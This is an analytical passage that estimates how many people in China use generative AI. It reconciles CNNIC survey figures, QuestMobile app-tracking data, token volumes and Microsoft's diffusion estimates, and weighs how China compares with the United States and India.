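CNNIC doesn't give QuestMobile's number of native app users for December 2025, but readers can estimate it from two other QuestMobile figures in the 57th report. Total time in AI apps, which QuestMobile labels "AIGC" (AI-generated content), rose by 510 million hours, or 176.7%, between December 2024 and December 2025. The average user of native apps spent 143.2 minutes in them.

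510 million / 1.767 = 289 million hours in December 2024

289 million + 510 million = 799 million hours in December 2025

799 million × 60 / 143.2 = 335 million users

This works only if the "AIGC" category contains the same apps as the native category. CNNIC's footnote describes AIGC only as applications that use AI to generate content, a description that could also cover AI plug-ins and phone makers' assistants.

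QuestMobile's other figures suggest that the two categories are at least very close. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives 546 million monthly users of native apps in September 2026, up 82.1% in a year, which implies 300 million in September 2025. According to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026), the number was 499 million in May 2026. An estimate of 335 million for December 2025 fits between the September 2025 and May 2026 figures.

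Including plug-ins would give a much less believable result. Plug-in users averaged 34.7 minutes a month. Even 400 million of them, well below the 639 million QuestMobile reports for September 2026, would account for 231 million of the 799 million hours. That would leave enough time for only 238 million native app users, fewer than QuestMobile had recorded three months earlier.

Phone makers' assistants are harder to rule out because people use them for only 5.7 minutes a month. These assistants had roughly 670 million users in September 2025, based on the growth rate 杨 gives. Removing their share of the hours would lower the estimate for native apps to 308 million. It is therefore safe to put the figure above 300 million, and 335 million is the best single estimate.

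The 176.7% is growth in time spent, while the 141.7% is growth in the number of users. The time figure doesn't cover all the time the 602 million users spent on generative AI, because many of them used products outside the category. A reader could assume it does, because the blue book on China's internet, as 欧阳 reports it, gives the growth in time directly after the 602 million users.

People also spent far less time on AI apps than on short video. Time spent on short video grew by 9.43 billion hours over the same year, or 14.1%, which puts the total at about 76 billion hours in December 2025, roughly 95 times the total for AI apps. Short video added 18 times as many hours as AI apps did, although AI had the fastest growth of any category CNNIC lists.

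### From 335 million to 602 million

The two figures differ by 267 million people. Roughly 84 million of that difference comes from users who told CNNIC they hadn't used an AI app.

That leaves 518 million people who had used an app in the past six months, compared with the 335 million QuestMobile recorded in December. For both numbers to be right, about 183 million people must have used an app between July and November but not in December, or used one that QuestMobile doesn't class as native.

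Occasional use could easily produce a difference this large. Suppose 255 million people open an AI app every month, and another 320 million each have a one-in-four chance of opening one in any given month. In a single month, a tracker would record the 255 million regular users and 80 million of the occasional ones, or 335 million. Over six months, about 82% of the occasional users, or 263 million people, would open an app at least once, bringing the six-month total to 518 million.

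These two groups are invented, and nobody has published the real pattern. But the example only assumes that many people use a chatbot a few times a year, which wouldn't be strange.

The survey and the phone records agree less well if QuestMobile counts second phones. Its total for mobile internet users in September 2025 was about 13% above CNNIC's for that December. Reducing the 335 million in proportion gives just under 300 million people, so even more of the users in the survey would have to be occasional ones. An overcount of several tens of millions in the survey would also explain part of the gap, and the phone records aren't enough to rule one out.

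App-use records are better for checking growth. QuestMobile (2025) reported that AIGC apps gained more than 92 million monthly users in the year to January 2025, an increase of 244.7%, which implies a total of about 130 million. The 2025 figures in the next table come from this kind of calculation.

| Date (tracker / survey) | Native AI apps, monthly users | CNNIC's users | First as a share of second |
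|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 / December 2024 | 130 million | 249 million | 52% |
| May 2025 / June 2025 | 269 million | 515 million | 52% |
| December 2025 | 335 million | 602 million | 56% |
| May 2026 / June 2026 | 499 million | over 700 million | up to 71% |

Both series doubled in the first half of 2025, which is further evidence that the jump in CNNIC's count was real. The tracker's growth is measured from January 2025, which includes the first days of DeepSeek's fame. Its total for December 2024 was probably lower, so recorded use probably grew even faster than the survey figure.

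The table also suggests that most of the 176.7% increase in hours came from additional users rather than from people spending longer with the apps. The 289 million hours of December 2024, divided among 130 million users, come to roughly 133 minutes each. A year later the average was 143 minutes.

In 2026, monthly users of native apps grew much faster than CNNIC's total, rising by almost half in five months while CNNIC's total rose by about a sixth in six. Many occasional users may have started using the apps monthly. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports CNNIC's finding that use of AI assistants and productivity tools more than doubled in a year, much faster than the number of users. CNNIC's figure of "over 700 million" may also be too low, especially if CNNIC projected it from older data. At December's ratio of survey users to monthly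 app users, 499 million monthly users would correspond to nearly 900 million users in the survey.

### Recorded totals above 602 million

QuestMobile also publishes totals higher than CNNIC's. It counted 729 million monthly users of AI apps in September 2025, up from 680 million in June, according to the news site Parameter. That total includes AI features inside apps such as Baidu and Douyin, which attract far more people than standalone AI apps.

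QuestMobile's figures for the last months of 2025 put the number of users at about 300 million or more than 700 million, depending on what counts as an AI app. A writer could therefore cite QuestMobile to argue either that CNNIC's figure of 602 million is too high or that it is too low.

The figures differ most for AI that comes with the phone. In CNNIC's survey, 249 million people said they had used a built-in assistant. QuestMobile had counted about 670 million a few months earlier, well over twice as many, and by September 2026 its count had risen to 783 million.

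Many of these people may not know that they are users. One product in the category is a feature on OPPO phones that guesses what the owner needs and offers a suggestion. 杨 reports that it had 115 million monthly users in September 2026. QuestMobile describes this kind of use as "unconscious triggering". Some of these suggestions may follow simple rules and involve no generative AI.

The survey's 249 million is more useful for questions about who has chosen to use generative AI, because QuestMobile's count is closer to the number of people whose phones offer AI features.

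### Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yuanbao

The user totals and time for all native apps in the next table come from TechNode and 杨. 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026) reports how often people used each product. All the data are QuestMobile's.

| | Monthly users, May 2026 | Monthly users, September 2026 | Daily users, 30 September 2026 | Uses per user, September | Minutes per user, September |
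|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 419 million | 181 million | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| Qwen | 167 million | 158 million | 29 million | under 20 | – |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 123 million | – | 65.9 | 136.7 |
| Yuanbao | – | – | – | 38.7 | 78.6 |
| All native AI apps | 499 million | 546 million | – | 88.2 | 173.5 |

(杨 has 64.9 uses for DeepSeek, which may be a misprint. Neither 杨 nor 金融界 gives a user total for Yuanbao.)

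Adding up the users of each product counts some people two or three times. The monthly user counts for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek added up to 700 million in September, but all native apps together had only 546 million different users. At least 154 million of the 700 million must therefore be repeats, such as someone who uses both Doubao and DeepSeek being counted twice. The sum matches CNNIC's "over 700 million" for mid-2026 by coincidence, so it doesn't confirm the survey.

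The user counts for native apps, plug-ins, phone makers' AI and desktop programs (26 million) add up to 1.99 billion, about 600 million more than China's population. QuestMobile's figure of 1.157 billion for "general AI assistants" is also suspect, because it is higher than CNNIC's count of all internet users in China. QuestMobile splits this figure into percentages for phone makers, native apps and other forms, which suggests that it added the forms together without correcting for people who use more than one.

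The averages in the table also show the overlap. Users of native apps spent an average of 173.5 minutes a month in them, more than the average for Doubao, DeepSeek or Yuanbao, possibly because the overall average combines the time a person spends in several apps. Doubao accounted for nearly three-fifths of all time spent in native apps.

Growth has been just as lopsided. Doubao had 172 million monthly users in September 2025, when it overtook DeepSeek, and gained 247 million over the next year. All native apps together gained 246 million. Almost 60% of native apps were already losing users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Parameter. The national total can therefore rise while most AI companies lose users.

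Daily figures are the best available guide to habitual use. On 30 September 2026, 43% of Doubao's monthly users opened it, compared with 18% of Qwen's. Doubao's 181 million daily users are about a quarter of CNNIC's total for mid-2026. The number of people who use at least one AI app daily must be higher, but adding Qwen's 29 million daily users to Doubao's would again count some people twice.

QuestMobile's newest figures, for October 2026, cover AI office tools. 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) reports 193 million monthly users across phones and computers, up from the 142 million that 杨 gives for September. About three-quarters of that rise came from Qwen's office assistant, which went from 7.9 million users to 46.7 million in a month. The growth may be real, but QuestMobile may also have started counting the assistant in more places, such as inside Alibaba's workplace app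 DingTalk. Quoting the jump as a change in how people work is unwise until QuestMobile explains it.

### Use after the promotions

Qwen gained more monthly users than any other AI app between January and March 2026, the period of the Spring Festival giveaways, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI app market*. In September it had only 5% fewer monthly users than in May. DeepSeek's monthly users fell by the same proportion, so the end of the giveaways may not explain Qwen's drop. A comparison that starts in May also misses anyone who collected a voucher in February and had stopped using the app by April.

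The giveaways seem to have done more to attract users than to make them regular users. Qwen had more monthly users than DeepSeek in September, but they opened it fewer than 20 times each, compared with about 66 times for DeepSeek's users. Qwen may also have had many light users before the giveaways, so its low use per person can't be attributed entirely to them.

Across all native apps, the number of users rose between May and September, while average monthly use per person fell from 92.7 to 88.2 times and from 183 to 173.5 minutes. QuestMobile attributes the lower frequency to fading interest in AI agents, not to the end of promotions. Newer users may be less keen than earlier ones, which would lower the average even if nobody changed their habits.

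Doubao followed the same pattern. Its average user spent 7.8% less time in the app in September than in June, but it gained users, so total time stayed roughly flat. DeepSeek lost users over the summer, but those who remained spent 9.5% more time in the app. A count of monthly users would show Doubao pulling ahead of DeepSeek, but not that DeepSeek's users had become more active.

Free offers affect office tools too. Tencent reported in November 2026 that its work assistant, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users. A free offer for WorkBuddy had ended on 15 November, three days before the announcement, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). The 10 million figure therefore probably reflects the free period, and only later figures can show how many people stayed.

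### Tokens as a third measure

Chinese officials increasingly quote the number of tokens that AI models process. A token is a unit of text, often a piece of a word. Models in China were processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day by June 2025, according to a government press conference that CNNIC cites. 欧阳 put a more recent figure, 140 trillion, in a November 2026 headline, but it dates from March of that year.

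Token use grew more than fourfold in those nine months, while CNNIC's count of users grew by about 36% in the whole year to June 2026. Daily token use in March 2026 was more than a thousand times its level two years earlier, a far larger increase than was possible in any count of people.

Token use and the number of users don't move together because software must account for most of the tokens. Divided among 600 to 700 million users, 140 trillion tokens a day is at least 200,000 each, about as much text as a long novel. The average user of native apps spent less than five minutes a day in them in December 2025, which is too little time to read or write that much.

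Part of the token volume comes from how chatbots work. A model usually processes the earlier conversation again each time it answers, along with any documents the user has added, so a short question late in a long chat can require thousands of tokens. Agents multiply the number of tokens used. A programming agent may read dozens of files, write code, test it and start again, calling the model at every step while its user does something else. A company that has a model sort a million customer reviews also uses a great many tokens, though perhaps only one employee is involved.

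WorkBuddy, which Tencent launched in March 2026, is an extreme case. Its daily users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or up to 10 million each. By November, it was using over two-thirds as many tokens as the whole country had in March. Tencent's management told investors that some customers spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens.

If a few thousand such customers doubled their use, the national token count would rise noticeably while the number of users stayed the same. Millions of older people could also start asking Doubao one question a week, which would add them all to CNNIC's count but hardly change the number of tokens. Token volumes are useful for estimating demand for computing power, but they can't be used to check the 602 million figure.

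## How to compare China with other countries

Published figures can make China look far ahead of the United States in generative AI use, or far behind it. CNNIC's figure of 42.8% for China in December 2025 is 14.5 percentage points above Microsoft's estimate of 28.3% for the United States in the second half of that year. But Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) also gives a figure for China, 16.3%, which is 12 points below the US estimate.

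Neither comparison is sound. With ages and recall periods matched as far as the data allow, the two countries were about level at the end of 2025. The claim that China has more users than any other country is much safer, because few countries have enough people to match its total.

### What has to match

Two national rates are comparable if they cover the same ages, time period and products, and if researchers collected them in a similar way. Hardly any pair meets all these conditions, so it helps to know how much each difference matters.

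The recall period greatly affects the figure. CNNIC's count of app users over six months is about one and a half times the number in a single month's phone records. Asking whether people have *ever* used a product gives an even higher figure.

The age range covered can change a country's rate by several percentage points. CNNIC divides the number of users by the whole population, while Microsoft covers only people aged 15 to 64. Leaving out children and most pensioners raises the rate even if the number of users stays the same.

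The choice of which products to count matters most when countries use different ones. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank study that ranks countries by visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user. That measure may work for Canada, but it would miss nearly all generative AI use in China.

| Source | Country and date | People covered | Use counted | Method | Result |
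|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC | China, December 2025 | Whole population | Any product, once in six months | Phone survey | 42.8% |
| QuestMobile | China, December 2025 | Phone users | Native AI apps, once in a month | App records | about 335 million |
| Microsoft | China, second half of 2025 | Ages 15 to 64 | Selected sites and apps | Computer records, scaled up | 16.3% |
| Microsoft | United States, second half of 2025 | Ages 15 to 64 | Selected sites and apps | Computer records, scaled up | 28.3% |
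| Pew Research Center | United States, published March 2024 | Adults | ChatGPT, ever | Survey | 23% |

The last row, which Misra and colleagues cite, allows a fairly good comparison for 2024. CNNIC's rate for June 2024, 16.4% of the population, also seems to count anyone who had ever used generative AI. Pew's figure leaves out Americans who had used only other chatbots, so the American rate is too low. Removing children from the Chinese figure wouldn't close the gap, because internet users aged 19 and under were more likely than average to use generative AI in that survey. The United States was therefore ahead in the first half of 2024, before DeepSeek became famous.

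### How Microsoft estimates a country's rate

Microsoft has usage data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share it. From these records it works out what percentage of computer users visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. It then scales this up to everyone aged 15 to 64, including people who use only a phone. Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, give the basic formula:

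AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

The data include many people who barely use their computers, so the team excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. This limit applies to all recorded activity, not just time spent on AI, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the estimates. Somebody who works on a PC all day and opens ChatGPT briefly can still count. Excluding people who barely use their computers raises the rate, since few of them would have visited an AI site on that computer.

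In some countries most people refuse to share their data. If the share who agree is below the world average, Microsoft mixes the country's own result with the global one. If a country's agreement rate is half the average, half of its estimate comes from its own data and half from global data.

Microsoft next estimates how many people have a computer. It counts active Windows devices, divides by Windows' market share to include other systems, and divides again by the working-age population. It then scales the result so that the country with the fewest computers per person gets 0.1 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1. The scaled number is relative, so it isn't the percentage of people who own a computer.

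For phones, Microsoft takes the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic from the analytics firm StatCounter and assumes that AI use follows the same ratio. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its region's average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. Finally, it subtracts the estimated number of people who use AI on both kinds of device.

For example, suppose 30% of a country's computer users visit AI sites, its computer factor is 0.37, and it has 1.5 times as much mobile traffic as desktop traffic.

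Desktop: 30% × 0.37 = 11.1%

Mobile: 11.1% × 1.5 = 16.7%

Overlap: 11.1% × 16.7% = 1.9%

Total: 11.1% + 16.7% − 1.9% = 25.9%

Suppose half of these AI users prefer a chatbot that isn't on Microsoft's list. The computer records show 15% instead of 30%, and the final estimate falls to 13.4%. The later steps don't correct the error, because the phone estimate is a multiple of the desktop one.

The method's advantages are that it treats 147 economies alike, doesn't depend on people's memory and can pick up a change within weeks. Misra and colleagues checked their results against Google searches for "ChatGPT" and found a similar pattern in several developing countries. That check can't support the estimate for China, because Google's search engine and ChatGPT are both blocked there.

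### What Microsoft finds for China

The first three columns of figures come from Microsoft. The last comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news story about Microsoft's September update, which has no figure for China, India or Germany.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
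| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | nearly 50% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | – |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% | – |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

China's gain of 0.1 points in early 2026 is the smallest of any economy on Microsoft's list. Such a small gain is very hard to believe, because the quarter included the Spring Festival giveaways and QuestMobile's monthly count was rising fast.

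Misra and colleagues give two figures for China, which cover different periods. The 15.4% in their table uses data going back to late 2024, so it includes the months before DeepSeek became popular. Their text says that China's share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's release in January 2025, and the 20% is a three-month average from the end of that rise.

The text gives China more than 195 million users, or 20% of the working-age population, which implies a working-age population of about 975 million. On that base, the 16.3% for the second half of 2025 would be about 159 million people. Microsoft's estimate therefore seems to have fallen after the middle of 2025, while CNNIC's count rose by 87 million. Differences in how Microsoft averaged the months may explain some of the fall, but people were also moving between chatbots at the time.

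In the same paper, China's rate among people with internet access is 16.7%. To get this from 15.4%, the team must have assumed that about 92% of people in China are online. That matches the higher of the two rates CNNIC publishes, the one for the International Telecommunication Union. With CNNIC's main rate for December 2024, 78.6%, the result would be 19.6%.

Descriptions of these reports often get the base wrong. Technology Magazine's *Microsoft* describes the measure as a percentage of the entire population, although it covers only ages 15 to 64. Even Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* says that roughly one in six *people worldwide* use generative AI. That would be almost 1.4 billion people, whereas one-sixth of those aged 15 to 64 is about 900 million. IT之家 reports 1% growth in the world rate, which rose from 17.8% to 18.8%, an increase of one percentage point, or 5.6%.

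### CNNIC's figure on Microsoft's terms

Converting CNNIC's figure to Microsoft's age range and a one-month period shows how much of the gap comes from definitions. Adjusting for age widens the gap. People aged 20 to 59 make up 68.5% of CNNIC's users, or 412 million. That is 42% of China's 975 million people aged 15 to 64, without counting any users aged 15 to 19 or 60 to 64.

CNNIC doesn't publish figures for those two groups, so we have to guess. China has 156 million internet users aged 10 to 19. If half are 15 or over and about 85% of that half use generative AI, they add some 65 million users. Of the 31 million generative AI users aged 60 and over, perhaps 12 million are under 65. The total is then about 490 million, or 50% of the age group.

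Adjusting for the recall period lowers the share instead. QuestMobile's 335 million monthly app users are 56% of CNNIC's 602 million, so applying that ratio to the 50% gives about 28%. If QuestMobile counts second phones as extra people, the share is nearer 25%.

| Step | China's rate |
|---|---|
| CNNIC's figure, whole population, six months | 42.8% |
| Ages 15 to 64, six months | about 50% |
| Ages 15 to 64, one month | about 25% to 28% |
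| Microsoft's estimate, second half of 2025 | 16.3% |

The recall period therefore accounts for most of the difference between 50% and 16.3%, but it leaves a gap of roughly 9 to 12 points. (The calculation assumes that monthly users have the same age mix as six-month users. If regular users are mostly of working age, the rate would be a little higher.)

### Why Microsoft's estimate is too low

The most likely reason for the remaining gap is that Microsoft doesn't count Doubao. Misra and colleagues list 19 products, including DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao or Moonshot's Kimi. Microsoft may have added products since, but its 2026 report still refers readers to this paper for the method.

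Doubao had 172 million monthly users in September 2025, out of about 300 million for all native AI apps, so at least 128 million people were using only other apps. If the listed products included all of those other apps, they could reach between 128 million and 300 million people, depending on how many Doubao users also used a listed product. For ages 15 to 64, that is between 11% and 25%. Microsoft's 16.3% falls within this range, so Doubao's absence from the list could explain the whole gap by itself.

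It would also explain the timing. When many people were trying DeepSeek, Microsoft's estimate for China more than doubled, much as CNNIC's count did. Once Doubao overtook DeepSeek, Microsoft's estimate stopped following the Chinese figures. Someone who switched from DeepSeek to Doubao would have appeared in Microsoft's data to have stopped using AI.

Microsoft's reliance on computers is also a problem. In December 2025, 99.6% of China's internet users went online by phone, but only 32.5% used a desktop computer and 31.2% a laptop, according to CNNIC. At least four in ten generative AI users, or 250 million people, had used neither a website nor a desktop program. Microsoft has to infer these people from web traffic, which is a poor guide to AI use in a country where most people use AI in an app.

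Microsoft doesn't publish how many Chinese computer owners agree to share their data. If few do, its estimate for China relies more on the world average. China's rate in the second half of 2025 equaled the world's, but this may be a coincidence, because Microsoft mixes in the world average before it adjusts for computers and phones.

Misra and colleagues warn that their Chinese data are partly limited. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that the measure leaves out AI built into other software. This omission lowers the estimate for every country, but perhaps more for China, where many people use AI through a phone maker's assistant or a search app.

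An error this large also affects the global figure. Replacing China's 16.3% with 25% to 28% would add roughly 85 to 115 million users. With about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 worldwide, that would raise the world's rate for the second half of 2025 from 16.3% to about 18%.

Microsoft's figures for China are useful mainly as evidence of the DeepSeek surge. The figures are more informative about countries where people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and they work better for tracking one country over time than for ranking countries a few points apart.

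### Why online surveys give higher rates for China

Many international surveys use online panels, groups of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. These panels exclude people who are offline. That hardly matters in a country like Norway, where almost everyone is online, but in China it leaves out a fifth of the population, hardly any of whom use generative AI.

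Panels also tend to attract younger people who like trying things on their phones. CNNIC's own data show how much the result can rise depending on which people are included, even with the same question in the same survey.

| People included | Rate of use, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Whole population | 42.8% |
| All internet users | 53.5% |
| Internet users aged 20 to 59 | 55% |
| Internet users aged 20 to 49 | 66% |
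| Internet users aged 20 to 39 | 74% |

Survey companies can correct for age by setting quotas, but enthusiasm is harder to correct for. Suppose that among internet users aged 20 to 59, those who use generative AI are twice as likely to join a panel as those who don't. The panel would then show a usage rate of 71% instead of 55%. If they were three times as likely, it would show 79%.

An online survey that finds 70% or 80% of Chinese adults using generative AI doesn't prove that CNNIC's count is too low, because each could be accurate for the people it reached.

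American panels attract enthusiasts too, but the errors probably don't cancel out completely when a single survey covers both countries. A Chinese panel made up mainly of graduates in big cities is further from the national average than a similar American panel, because China has many more people who are offline or have little schooling. If a survey puts China far ahead, the gap may reflect this difference as much as any difference in AI use. Readers should check whether the report describes its results as covering "adults" or "internet users", how it recruited people, and whether it set quotas for education and rural areas as well as age and sex.

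### Does China have the most users?

China almost certainly has more generative AI users than the United States, because CNNIC's figure of 602 million is far larger than the entire US population of about 340 million. This would still be true if CNNIC's survey had overcounted by 50 million, or if the comparison used monthly users, since China's 335 million monthly app users are about as many as the whole US population.

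India is the only country that could have more generative AI users than China. It has roughly a billion people aged 15 to 64, slightly more than China. Misra and colleagues called China the world's largest AI market in 2025, but Microsoft's newer estimates, from early 2026, put usage in this age group at 17.6% in India and 16.4% in China. That would be about 175 million users in India and 160 million in China.

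India appears to lead only if the Chinese figure leaves out Doubao. By QuestMobile's monthly count, China had about twice as many users in December 2025 as Microsoft estimates for India. Microsoft may well be undercounting India too, since many Indians also go online only by phone, and its measure leaves out assistants inside messaging apps. But by September 2026 China had 546 million monthly users of native AI apps, or around 480 million after allowing for second phones. India would match that only if about half of its working-age population used AI every month, nearly three times the rate Microsoft found in early 2026.

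It is therefore fair to say that China probably has more generative AI users than any other country. CNNIC's 602 million isn't enough on its own to support that claim, because no Indian count in that comparison uses CNNIC's six-month definition.

### Does China have a higher rate than the United States?

The evidence doesn't clearly show whether China or the United States had the higher rate of generative AI use at the end of 2025. China's matched rate of 25% to 28% is so close to Microsoft's 28.3% for the United States that small errors in either figure could reverse the order.

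The match is also incomplete. The Chinese rate comes from phones on which someone opened an AI app, so it leaves out people who used AI only on a website. The American rate comes from computers, with phone use inferred from web traffic. If Americans do more of their AI chatting on phones than web traffic suggests, their true rate is higher than 28.3%. But Microsoft removed people who rarely use their computers, which pushes the American estimate up. Both figures mostly leave out AI features inside other software.

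China may have since overtaken the United States. The same calculation with QuestMobile's 499 million monthly users for May 2026 gives 37% to 42% of people aged 15 to 64, compared with Microsoft's 33.0% for the United States between April and June. The exact size of the lead is unreliable because the calculation uses the age mix from December.

A better test would be to ask random samples in both countries the same question, with the same recall period and examples of local products. Without such a survey, a writer can say that China was behind the United States in early 2024 and had roughly caught up by the end of 2025. The claim that China has overtaken the United States is plausible for 2026, but a comparison of phone records with computer records isn't enough to support it.
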